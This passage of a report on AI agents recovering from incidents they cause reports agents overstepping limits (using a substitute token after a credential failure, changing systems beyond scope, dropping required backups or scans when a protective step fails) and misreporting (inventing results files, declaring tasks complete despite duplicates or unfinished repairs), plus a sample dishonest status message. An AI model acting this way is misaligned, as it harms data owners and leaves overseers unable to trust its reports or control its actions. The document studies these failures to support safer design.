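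Before it starts, the agent should also decide what would make it abandon the repair, such as an error rate above 35% on any copy or a third failed attempt. Otherwise it might stick with a wrong theory. Clark and colleagues found that agents often took the first plausible anomaly for the cause and read later evidence as support for it. In one problem, a changed password kept a program from connecting to its database. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, and one did so after mentioning the password-setting command several times. A condition such as "if it still crashes with twice the memory, memory is not the cause" would have given them a reason to look elsewhere.

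### Dry runs and small trials

Many tools have a dry-run option, which shows what a command would do without doing it. Before deleting rows from a database, an agent can run a search with the same condition. If it expects 40 rows and gets 40,000, it can stop before causing another incident.

An agent can also rehearse a whole plan. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system that runs a proposed plan on shadow copies of the files and rejects it if any step fails or breaks a security rule. The real files may change after the rehearsal, so ARGUS compares them with their earlier state before carrying out the plan, and rejects the plan if they differ.

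A rehearsal on copies can't show how the change behaves under real traffic, so the agent should next try it on a small part of the live system. It should pick a part where the fault is visible, because a copy of the service that receives no requests will look healthy whatever the change does. For deleted records, it might restore 20 of 2,000, including some that customers have since re-entered. Even if this trial succeeds, it is weak evidence about the load the full change will create, as Google's experience with many programs restarting at once in June 2025 showed. The agent should therefore extend the change in stages, for example from one copy of the service to three and then to all 12.

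### Repeating a failed call

When a step fails with an error, the agent has to decide whether to retry it. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* advises developers to classify each failure before attempting recovery and to retry only when the failure is transient. It also recommends a retry budget, which caps the number of attempts.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, divide errors into four kinds:

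| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A dropped connection or a rate limit | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | An edit fails because a required field is empty | Correct the value that the error names and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The service refuses permission | Stop calling and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A missing file, or a command that ends with an error code | No fixed answer: try another path or command, or report |

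By this classification, the credential mismatch that began the PocketOS incident was probably unrecoverable for the agent, which should have told someone. Instead, it treated the error as fixable and used another token.

Woo and colleagues studied whether the way an error reaches the model changes how the model responds. Normally the harness puts the error text into the tool's result, where it is one more item in a long conversation. They compared this with a separate note that restated the error, with or without a sentence of guidance such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters across two controlled studies and a test of a working implementation.

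The first study tested its main group of six models on 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. When the error stayed in the tool's result, five of the six retried the call after a transient error at most 37% of the time, and one of those five never did. With a separate note about the error, the same five responded correctly to transient and fixable errors almost every time.

In that study, the note replaced the failed call in the conversation, which caused one Llama model with 8 billion parameters to start repeatedly calling the tool after unrecoverable errors. The researchers added "Do not call any tool again", but the model didn't stop in any of 60 cases. When they instead put the note in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

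The second study found the same problem in a larger Llama model. The model stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with no intervention, after 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and after 100% when the failed call stayed in the context and the note followed it. For the other models, keeping or removing the failed call made little difference on average. A harness that removes failed calls from the context may therefore prevent some models from giving up when they should.

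In the third study, the researchers built the notes into the software that runs the models, with rules that classify errors by their wording. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberately failing tools, the notes raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. They had no measurable effect on another set of tasks. The rules gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, and a program that knew the exact kind of each fault did 17 to 19 points better. Developers could get some of that benefit by having each tool report its type of failure.

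In the same study, a coding agent worked on six small projects where a data service refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other. It wrote a results file anyway in 33% of runs with the first model and 50% with the second, and it must have made up those results. Twelve runs is a small sample, but invented data is a serious risk during an incident because it can hide the loss of real data.

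Woo and colleagues warn that advice to retry can cause duplicate writes or payments. They would limit such advice to read-only calls, idempotent calls and calls that the receiving system checks for duplicates. For any other call, the client has to find out what happened to the first attempt. Their experiments did not measure side effects.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label attached to a request so that the receiving service can detect repeats. Suppose an agent has overcharged 300 customers and is refunding them. It sends the refund for customer 118 with the key "refund-incident-42-customer-118", and the request times out. The agent resends the request with the same key. If the service has already paid the refund, it returns the original result and pays nothing more. If the first request never arrived, the service pays now. If the first request is still on its way, the service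 acts on whichever arrives first and ignores the other.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking before a retry can't give the same guarantee. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend a lost request. A request delayed for longer than the agent waits looks exactly the same to the agent as a lost one, so the agent resends it too, and the action happens twice. Waiting longer solves this only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

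The paper also tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs against six simulated services. When told to act exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs if it had taken effect and only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. If the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Letting agents attach an idempotency key to every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

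Some client programs also resend failed requests automatically, without reporting the retries to the model. In the same tests, these hidden retries reduced the share of runs that succeeded without duplicates from 72% to 50%. An agent's record may therefore show one refund request when more than one was sent.

A key has to stay the same across attempts at one operation and differ between operations. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* builds its keys from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a rounded time. If a new session with a different identity recalculated such a key an hour later, it would get a different key, and the service would pay the refund again. The agent should therefore save each key with its notes before sending the request.

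Many services don't accept idempotency keys. With those services, the agent can sometimes use an idempotent operation, such as "set the balance to €50" instead of "add €20". Making the change only if the balance is still €30 also avoids overwriting a payment that arrived in the meantime.

### Alternative routes that drop a protection

If a step keeps failing, an agent may look for another way to reach its goal, which may lack a protection the original had. Ma and colleagues tested this with seven models and 12 workflows. Each workflow required the agent to back up a file before changing it, to scan a file and check authorisation before uploading it, or to check access before querying a database. In some runs, the researchers made the protective step fail temporarily.

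After such a failure, agents dropped the protection and carried on in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When the researchers injected faults at random instead, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so someone checking only the finished work would have found nothing wrong.

Agents also went without a required protection in 33.5% of runs where nothing failed, so failures explain only part of the problem. The models differed widely. GPT-4.1 mini skipped protections from the outset in 25 of the 36 runs with a targeted fault, while DeepSeek Flash kept them in all 36. Five of the seven models belong to series from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

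In a second experiment with four models, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in seven of 36 runs when the protective step could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Another model showed no such trend. In 68 runs, agents continued with an unprotected operation even after a verification tool had correctly shown that the protection was missing.

During incident recovery, protective steps often depend on systems that are already malfunctioning. Suppose an agent plans to copy a live database and then restore a backup over it, but the copying tool times out. If the agent restores the backup anyway, the website may come back, but nobody can recover the data added since the backup.

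A safeguard must still apply when the agent switches to a different method. One way to ensure this is to state the safeguard as a condition on the dangerous action instead of as a step in a procedure. The instruction "Run the snapshot tool, then restore" leaves it unclear what to do if the tool fails. "Never restore over a database unless a complete copy of its current state exists" still applies in that case, and the agent can satisfy it with any tool that makes such a copy. The agent must make the copy before changing the data, because a copy made afterward won't preserve the original contents. If no available method satisfies the condition, the agent should stop and ask for help.

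ARGUS enforces such conditions outside the model, immediately before each sensitive operation. In 864 runs with four models, Ma and colleagues recorded 97 losses of protection, all in runs without enforcement. When services failed, GPT-4o mini completed nine of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when it also explained what was missing and suggested permitted alternatives. ARGUS's guarantee covers only operations that pass through it, so an agent with an unrestricted terminal could bypass it.

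### How well agents repair live systems

Three benchmarks from 2026 test agents on applications running on Kubernetes, a system that starts and connects programs across a group of machines. SREGym gives the agent one incident at a time. SRE-Marathon gives it about 60 overlapping faults over an hour. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives it an hour for each of 20 tasks and checks whether the service recovered and whether the repair was safe and lasting.

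| | SREGym (May) | SRE-Marathon (September) | Incident-Arena (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 78.5% of failures mitigated | 41.3 points out of 100, with at most 2.4% of faults repaired | 59.0% of attempts passed, averaged over reasoning settings |
| Change outside the permitted scope | No check described | Counts towards a separate risk figure | Fails the task |
| Forbidden operation | No check described | A single attempt halves the run's score | No separate category; exceeding the scope or damaging protected data fails the task |
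| Repair that does not last | Checks health after the agent submits, with no stated waiting period | No credit if the symptoms return before testers remove the fault | Fails if it does not survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger |

STRATUS, the system that undoes failed repairs, had the highest mitigation rate on SREGym when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code with the same model reached 75.6%, Codex with GPT-5.4 63.7%, and STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 40.4%. Agents got both the diagnosis and the mitigation right in 27% to 61% of runs. A recovered service is weak evidence that the agent understood the cause, because agents whose first diagnosis was wrong still ended the failure in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether unrelated glitches were present. Some did this by matching a symptom to a familiar remedy, others by noticing that the failure persisted and trying again.

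SRE-Marathon is harder in several ways. Tian and colleagues call the agent every two minutes and give it under two minutes to work. About six faults are active at any time, and each disappears after four to twelve minutes. A run's score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

where a, b and c are 1 if the agent linked the fault to the right alerts, located its cause and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets or deleting the benchmark's entire working area. None did. Changes outside the affected services don't lower the score, although they made up 22% and 35% of the actions of one agent, ReAct, with the two models tested.

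A method that combines a rule engine for grouping alerts with one model call per turn scored highest, at 41.3. A fixed script with no model came second, at 33.5. Agents usually acted on the right service but applied the wrong remedy. In one run, Claude Code identified the faulty service, tried two configuration changes that did nothing, had a third change rejected, and reached the correct rollback too late.

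These low repair rates reflect the load and the short time limits as well as the agents' abilities. ReAct repaired half of the faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten and 0.6% in the full runs, though the lighter runs also gave it more time. Tian and colleagues chose the two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly for their low price.

When Kimi K2.5 used four of the methods, there were 24% to 50% more slow or failed user requests afterwards than in a run where no agent acted. Some of this difference is probably chance, because one of the four methods made only five changes in three runs, and the researchers recorded each comparison run only once.

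Incident-Arena provides the most informative results on current models. Across 3,000 attempts, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 54.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 44.0% and GPT-6 Sol 39.3%. The other six models passed between 26% and 37%. More reasoning helped only a little. Eight models passed 39.2% at their lowest reasoning setting and 43.8% at their highest, which cost 2.3 times as much.

Finding the fault was often easier than completing the repair. Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of runs they made every change in the reference solution. Only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared success before the system had recovered, or left behind damage from the original fault, such as a backlog or duplicate records. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check. For example, some agents corrected a limit on database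 connections but later raised it past the permitted maximum.

Agents that left the system alone after completing the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made further changes. This difference may overstate the harm done by further changes, since an agent that sees remaining trouble has more reason to continue. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

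None of the three benchmarks includes a success rate for human engineers, but Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases in that test, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Testers injected the faults in all three benchmarks, so the agents were repairing failures they hadn't caused. An agent that caused a failure may still hold the false belief that led to it and have scripts running, but it would also know the exact command that did the damage. These differences could make it better or worse at the repair, so self-recovery, in which an agent corrects its own error without outside help, needs separate tests. The scores are also a poor guide to how well agents would restore deleted data, because most of the injected faults are wrong settings, faulty code or failing components.

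### When the incident is over

An incident is over when users can do their work, the data is complete and correct, the repair survives a restart, and responders have removed their temporary measures. An agent should check each condition separately, because a system can meet one without meeting the others.

To check that users can work, the agent should do what a user does, such as making a test booking, and watch error rates and response times under normal traffic. One successful attempt is not enough. Fu and colleagues altered a task so that an outside program reintroduced the database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. The ordinary tasks measure the service for three minutes under fresh traffic, which would catch this fault but not a slower one, such as the backlog of network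 settings at AWS in October 2025.

An agent should check the data separately. In 507 of the failed Incident-Arena attempts, duplicate or inconsistent records remained at the end. An agent can look for them by comparing the database with an outside source, such as payment records.

A repair can also disappear at the next restart. If an agent corrects a setting in a running program but not in the file the program reads its settings from, the service works until someone restarts it, perhaps weeks later. An automatic deployment tool can also undo the repair if its stored configuration still contains the wrong value. The agent should correct the file or stored configuration, then restart one copy of the program as a test while people are available to respond. Before restarting it, the agent must make sure that the restart won't destroy data that exists only in the running program.

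Temporary measures, such as paused jobs, silenced alerts, extra machines, limits on incoming requests or an access token with broader permissions than usual, are easy to forget because the service works with them in place. The agent should record each one when it introduces it, along with the original setting and the condition for removing it. Removing a measure is another change to a live system, so the agent should again write down what it expects to happen and check the result afterwards. During its October outage, AWS turned off automatic failover for its load balancers, then turned it back on 11 minutes before declaring the outage over. If it had left failover off, the service would have looked just as healthy, but the load balancers would have lacked that protection during the next fault.

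## Who decides: authority, escalation and handover

An agent with the right token can restore a backup over a live database or turn off failover for a few hours. These decisions affect other people's data and service, and having the token doesn't give the agent the authority to make them. Engineers settle who has that authority before an outage begins, using a system they borrowed from firefighters.

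### Incident command

American firefighters developed the Incident Command System around 1970, after crews from many agencies had trouble working together on California wildfires. Google adapted it for outages and describes its version in *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of its SRE handbook. An incident commander keeps track of the whole situation, decides what to do next and assigns the work. An operations lead, alone or with a team, makes the changes, and nobody else may change the system. A communications lead keeps users and managers informed. The commander keeps any role that nobody else has taken, so in a small incident one engineer may hold all three.

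The chapter explains the rule about changes with an invented outage. While the engineer on duty struggles to keep the remaining servers running, a colleague who wants to help makes a small change to them without telling anyone, and those servers fail too. Google calls this freelancing. An agent that keeps making repairs after an engineer has taken over is also freelancing, and it can make many more changes per minute than the colleague could.

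Throughout the incident, responders keep open a shared document that lists the current state, who holds each role and what responders have already tried. This record matters more when an agent takes part, because the agent's knowledge disappears when its session ends. An outgoing commander explicitly hands over command to the successor and stays until the successor accepts.

PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, publishes a similar guide called *Incident Response*. In the guide, the incident commander does no repair work and outranks everyone else on the call, including executives. The commander gives each task to a named person with a time limit and waits for that person to acknowledge it. Before a risky step, the commander asks whether anyone strongly objects, and goes ahead if nobody does.

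### Which roles the agent can fill

| Role | Can an agent that caused the failure fill it? |
|---|---|
| Incident commander | No, though it may have to contain the harm until it reaches someone |
| Operations lead | No, but it can carry out single changes that a person has approved |
| Communications lead | No, but it can draft messages for a person to check and send |
| Scribe | Partly. It can record what other responders do, but the harness should record the agent's own actions |
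| Expert on the change that failed | Yes. It has the exact commands, times and identifiers |

The commander has to judge whether the agent's account of the failure is right, and the agent can't check its own account independently. If it still mistakes a production database for a test database, every task it assigns as commander will be based on that error. It can do less harm as an expert, because someone else checks its answers against the system before acting on them.

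A fresh session of the same model is better suited to operations work because its context doesn't contain the first session's mistaken belief. It may still make the same mistake if it reads the same misleading file. It needs its own credentials so that logs record which session made each change.

Many users of coding agents have no team to divide the roles among. Jer Crane of PocketOS, for example, was the agent's user, the owner of the company and the person answering customers. Even then, the person can make the decisions while the agent investigates, proposes changes and makes only those the person approves.

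Google already lets some agents do operations work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from 0, where people do everything, to 4, where an agent manages a whole incident. At level 2, the agent can make a change after a person approves it. At level 3, it can act without approval in well-defined situations. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to production alerts, works at level 3 for minor incidents and level 2 for critical operations. If a separate safety program finds a high risk or something unusual in production, it lowers a level 3 request to level 2, so an engineer must approve the change.

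AI Operator is built to respond to alerts rather than to damage it has just caused. A sensible extension of Google's rule would count a failure the agent caused as a sign of high risk. The agent would then lose level 3 permissions for the rest of the incident, even if it had earned them before.

### What AI developers' rules imply

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's own rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by themselves.

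Error messages often suggest a fix, such as running a command again with a "force" option. Under the Spec, an agent should treat that suggestion as information, because the program that printed it can't authorise anything. The agent's own plan from before the failure doesn't authorise a repair either. If the plan includes "clean up old volumes" and the first volume the agent deleted turned out to be production, the plan is no reason to delete another.

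OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and most recoveries fit that description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new rule that a model should treat its side effects as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that follows this rule can't dismiss damage just because the system is probably a test environment.

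KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec, which says a model should make errors and risks visible and must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. If an engineer stops the agent halfway through a repair, the agent can warn that the half-finished state is dangerous, but it has to stop. The new version of the spec also bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, so an agent without permission to restore a database shouldn't pass the job to a sub-agent that has permission.

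Mowshowitz notes that the principle "Control and communicate side effects" used to be a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override, and is now a default that users can explicitly set aside. He regrets the change, although he consulted an AI model whose answer was that it made no practical difference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects. In an incident, the change might matter when a frightened user writes "just fix it, I don't care how". The user hasn't clearly accepted losing, say, a day's orders, so the agent should ask before treating the message as permission.

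KIberblick describes an example from the Spec that is close to the problem of repair. An agent pays invoices automatically, but asks before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed, because its standing permission doesn't cover the new circumstances. This case is easy because a late payment usually does little harm. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't help with difficult cases. A difficult case would be an agent that could restore a failing service now, at some risk to the service's data, while the owner is asleep.

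Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety. It also says that Claude should avoid drastic or irreversible actions, and that the moment before a destructive step is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Because waiting slows the work, Claude should also look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question or making choices that are easy to reverse.

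Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that applied this rule during recovery would leave a repair unfinished rather than use a borrowed administrator password to complete it. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

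These rules mostly concern the moment before a harmful action. They leave open how much an agent may do after the harm is done, who decides if the user doesn't own the damaged system, and how long the agent should wait for a reply. For example, the 2025 Spec has models default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Inaction is a safe default before anything has gone wrong, but it is less clearly safe when emails based on the damaged data are about to go out. A company has to fill these gaps in its own instructions. It also has to back those instructions with permissions, because OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

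### When to escalate

Five situations should make an agent pass the decision to a person.

| Trigger | Example | Why a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The next step is irreversible | Restoring an old backup over newer data | A wrong choice can't be corrected |
| The scope is unknown | A script changed records, but its log is incomplete | The repair may miss damage or add to it |
| The data belongs to other people | Customers' bookings, patients' files | Someone has to answer to them for the result |
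| Nobody granted the permission for this purpose | A token for managing web domains also deletes storage | The owner never considered this use |
| The first repair failed | Errors continue after the agent corrects a setting | The agent has misunderstood the failure |

The fourth trigger is easy to miss because the repair command may run without any technical obstacle. Permission for the original task doesn't automatically cover the repair. Suppose a shop asks an agent to raise the prices of 400 products, and a bad search condition makes it change 4,000. The agent has a list of all the old prices. It can correct the 400 under its original instructions. The shop would almost certainly want the old prices back for the other 3,600, but it never asked the agent to touch those products, and an employee may have edited some of them since. The agent should ask before restoring them, unless the shop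 has told it in advance that it may reverse its own changes. Customers have also bought things at the wrong prices. Cancelling their orders or sending refunds is a commercial decision that the original task doesn't cover.

A company can enforce this distinction outside the model. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that agents at Google have no standing access to production. They receive permissions on demand, and before a mitigation runs, the safety program checks that the mitigation targets an open incident. An agent that broke something during routine work would have to get new permission for the repair.

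For the fifth trigger, a repair counts as failed if the agent predicted an effect that didn't appear. Repeating a read-only request after a dropped connection doesn't count. Trying again may still be the best plan, as it was for STRATUS, which undid each failed attempt before retrying. But the second attempt rests on a theory that the agent formed just after its last one turned out wrong, and an engineer who knows the system may see the error immediately.

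Escalation works only if the message reaches someone who can act. Crane could not restore PocketOS's volume himself, and for more than a day he could not get a clear answer from the people able to do it. The user of a coding agent may also have no authority over the database that the agent damaged. The agent should tell its user and ask who owns the system. A company can save time by listing owners and their contact details in the agent's instructions.

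The agent should ask for one specific decision and give the options, their risks and the time by which it needs an answer. "May I restore the 09:59 backup to a separate machine? Production won't change" is a question an engineer can answer from a phone. While it waits, the agent can continue with read-only checks. Some harnesses have no working way for an agent to hand back a task, so even a well-chosen trigger for handover has no effect.

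### What a handover must contain

In the earlier example, an agent deletes 2,000 bookings at 10:00, someone notices at 10:40, and customers add 30 new bookings a minute. Suppose the agent hands over to an engineer at 10:50.

| The handover needs | In this case |
|---|---|
| The current state, with the time of each observation | At 10:49, 2,000 bookings were missing. The site is up and has taken about 1,500 new bookings since 10:00 |
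| The exact actions so far | The deletion command, its output and the place where the trace is stored |
| Operations that are running or have an unknown outcome | A restore to a separate copy started at 10:42 and should finish at 11:02. A request to export the payment records timed out |
| Temporary measures | At 10:43 the agent paused the job that emails customers without a booking |
| Deadlines | The paused emails expire at 14:00 |
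| Access | The agent's token can still delete records |
| The belief that led to the failure | The agent took the 2,000 bookings for test data because of a label in a file. It has not checked what else uses that label |
| The next decision | Whether to merge the missing bookings, and who gets a car that two customers have booked |

The engineer should act on the row about access immediately, by revoking the token or replacing it with a read-only one. An agent is most likely to leave out the row about the mistaken belief, since the damage may seem to be enough of an explanation. But if another script relies on the same label, it could delete more bookings that afternoon.

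A handover is complete only when the engineer taking over has accepted it. If the agent posts a note in a chat channel and nobody opens it, nobody is in charge of the incident. The engineer can confirm by repeating the current state and the next decision, which also reveals misunderstandings. From then on, the agent makes no changes unless the engineer asks for them. The engineer should keep the agent's session open, with read-only access, because it may hold details that the note leaves out.

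When AI Operator can't find a cause, or a situation falls outside its limits, it escalates and posts its whole investigation history to Google's incident system, so the engineer doesn't have to start again. However, the engineer may not have time to read several hundred steps. A short summary like the table above, with a link to the trace, is quicker to read and keeps the full history available. Separating observations from theories matters most when the receiver is another agent, which may otherwise adopt the original mistake along with the facts.

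### How often agents correct their own errors

Escalating every error would waste people's time if agents reliably fixed their own. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how often they do. The researchers collected 1,259 recorded runs, called ReInBench, in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several desktop programs. Two AI models marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every mark. An error counted as self-recovered if the agent removed the error or the obstacle it created, without outside help, before the run ended.

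The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed one step later and reopened the airline's page to continue the search.

| Tasks | Model | Runs | Errors | Self-recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) |
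| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) |
| Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) |

The gap between the two Claude models stayed about the same when the researchers compared only tasks on which all three desktop models had made errors. The lower web figure is harder to interpret because those runs used a different model and agent, and their records had no screenshots to confirm a recovery.

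The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. When agents showed any sign of noticing an error, they usually did so about one step after making it. Agents did much worse in Wang and colleagues' coding tasks, where they missed nearly 95% of earlier failures. The difference probably comes from feedback, because text in the wrong field is visible on the next screen, while a faulty function may look fine for hours.

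Agents usually failed to finish the job unless they recovered from every error. They completed 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of runs in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of runs in which they recovered from none.

Duan and colleagues also built a program, ReCoF, that predicts when an error occurs whether the agent will recover. It reads the goal and up to five recent steps. One part is trained on the outcomes of past errors, and the other, a language model, assesses how hard the current error looks. ReCoF combines their outputs and accounts for which model the agent runs on.

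For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF caught 64% of the errors the agent would not fix, and 72% of its warnings were right. If that agent made 100 errors and would leave 34 unfixed, ReCoF would flag about 22 of the 34, miss 12, and raise about eight false alarms. Missing 12 errors may be tolerable in a spreadsheet. The researchers tested only the predictions, so they don't know whether stepping in at those moments would have helped.

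The 52% rate doesn't apply to production damage. Three of the four models date from 2025, and the tasks were ordinary web and desktop work, where an agent can often recover by clicking somewhere else. An agent can't recover a deleted database that way, and waiting two more steps to see whether it recovers could allow two more deletions.

### Whether people should control recovery

The case for keeping people in command depends on their being available and competent. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, questioned whether they would be competent. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave operators with the hard ones. Operators who mostly watch a machine lose the practice they need to take over, which they have to do when something unusual has happened.

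Papapanagiotou and colleagues accept that engineers' work will change in this way. They consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work, and want engineers to design limits for agents and check the data used to test them. But AI Operator still escalates the incidents it can't solve, so engineers will have to handle unfamiliar incidents with less practice on familiar ones, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Regular drills would help, as would having engineers handle some routine incidents themselves.

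Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that people who review too much AI-written code start to approve it without really reading it. An engineer who receives 40 repair requests in a night may do the same, which is a reason to ask for approval only when one of the five triggers applies.

The 2024 report from the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, found that people usually still had to step in to resolve incidents that involved automation. But public incident reports, including those in the VOID, rarely cover faults that automation fixed unaided. Google's evidence has the opposite weakness, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run successfully across thousands of incidents but don't say what share it resolved correctly.

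The argument that people should decide because they are more competent than agents would weaken if agents improved, and it may already be weak for routine faults. Even with better agents, someone answerable for the company should decide who bears a loss, or set the rule in advance, because the decision depends on what the company owes to whom. Examples include whether the first or second customer gets a double-booked car, and whether to accept a day of poor service to protect data.

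### When nobody answers

If an agent escalates and gets no reply, it should not treat the silence as consent, because the message may be unread. The commander on a PagerDuty call can take silence as agreement because everyone has heard the proposal. The agent should keep the harm from growing while it tries the next person on the contact list, and the provider if the company has authorised it to.

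A rough calculation helps to show which actions are reasonable in the meantime. Suppose the failure costs h per minute and a person will arrive and fix it in t minutes. If the agent acts now, it ends the harm with probability p. If it fails, the original harm continues until the person arrives, and the attempt adds damage D. Acting has the lower expected cost if

(1 − p)(ht + D) < ht, which means p > D / (D + ht)

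If a failure costs €100 a minute and an engineer is due in 30 minutes, ht is €3,000. Restarting one copy of the service might add €300 of damage, so the agent needs only a 9% chance of success to justify it. Restoring an old backup over the live database might destroy €300,000 of orders, so the agent would need to be 99% sure of success, which it can't credibly claim when it has just misjudged the same system.

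If nobody will be available for 60 hours, the waiting cost rises to €360,000 and the required probability for the restore falls to about 45%. On those figures, gambling with the company's orders would be the better choice, but saving a copy of the live database first would make D much smaller. The calculation also leaves out permission. Even if it supports a restore, the agent isn't entitled to use a token it was never meant to have.

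The company should decide in advance what an agent may do alone. It could reasonably let the agent stop its own processes, save copies, pause jobs that would spread the damage, and disconnect named systems the business can manage without. Each permission needs a time limit and a way to reverse the action. The agent should wait for authorization before doing anything else, even if the outage lasts longer. It should set a time for its next check and keep the handover note current in the shared record, where the first person to respond can find it without access to the agent's session.

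## Reporting the failure and what is uncertain

People responding to an agent's failure usually start from the agent's report. If it is late or wrong, they may spend hours looking for a cause that the agent could have named at once. In AWS's Christmas Eve outage of 2012, engineers puzzled over failing requests for hours because a developer didn't realise they had run a maintenance process on production. An agent has its own commands in its context, so it can write "I ran this on production at 12:24 and the errors began afterwards" before it knows whether the two are connected.

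The first report should name the agent's own action as the known or suspected cause. The agent should send it as soon as it has stopped making changes, without waiting to be asked. The report should separate what the agent has observed from what it infers and what it doesn't know, list what the agent has stopped, and give the time of the next update. It can be much shorter than a handover note, because many of its readers will never work on the system.

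The failure report also has to reach someone. A user who is away from the screen won't see text in a coding agent's window, so the agent should also post the report to the incident chat or alerting tool if the company has given it access to one.

### A good message and a bad one

In the earlier example, an agent deletes 2,000 bookings at 10:00. Suppose the agent itself discovers the mistake at 10:40 and sends this message at 10:44:

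> At 10:00 I deleted 2,000 bookings from the production database. I took them for test data and did not check. I noticed at 10:40. At 10:43 I saw that the bookings were missing, and that the site was up and had taken about 1,300 new bookings since 10:00. The site is probably offering the cars from the deleted bookings to other people, but I have not checked. I don't know whether my script deleted anything else. I have stopped the script and paused the job that emails customers without a booking. A backup from 09:59 is loading onto a separate machine, but I don't know whether it is complete. I ask that nobody restore it over the live database, because that would erase the new bookings. I will send the next update at 11:05.

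A bad message about the same event might read:

> I am so sorry. I have made a catastrophic and unforgivable mistake. There was an issue with the database and some data may have been lost. I panicked and ignored everything I was told. I am now restoring the backup, and everything will be back to normal in 20 minutes. No other data was affected.

| Bad message | Good message | Effect on the responder |
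|---|---|---|
| "Some data may have been lost" | "I deleted 2,000 bookings from the production database" | Knows the cause, the place and the size, and doesn't look for a hardware fault |
| "I panicked" | "I took them for test data and did not check" | Can look for other scripts that make the same assumption |
| "No other data was affected" | Lists this as unknown | Checks for further damage |
| "I am now restoring the backup" | The backup is loading onto a separate machine | Doesn't have to find out whether the agent is overwriting live data |
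| "Back to normal in 20 minutes" | "Next update at 11:05" | Doesn't tell the rental desks to wait for a recovery that will take longer |
| Nothing about what has stopped | The script has stopped and the emails are on hold | Knows what is no longer spreading, and what someone must switch back on |
| Opens with an apology | Opens with the deletion | Can act after reading one sentence |

The 20 minutes in the bad message covers only loading the backup. Comparing the two databases and merging the missing bookings would take another 40 minutes.

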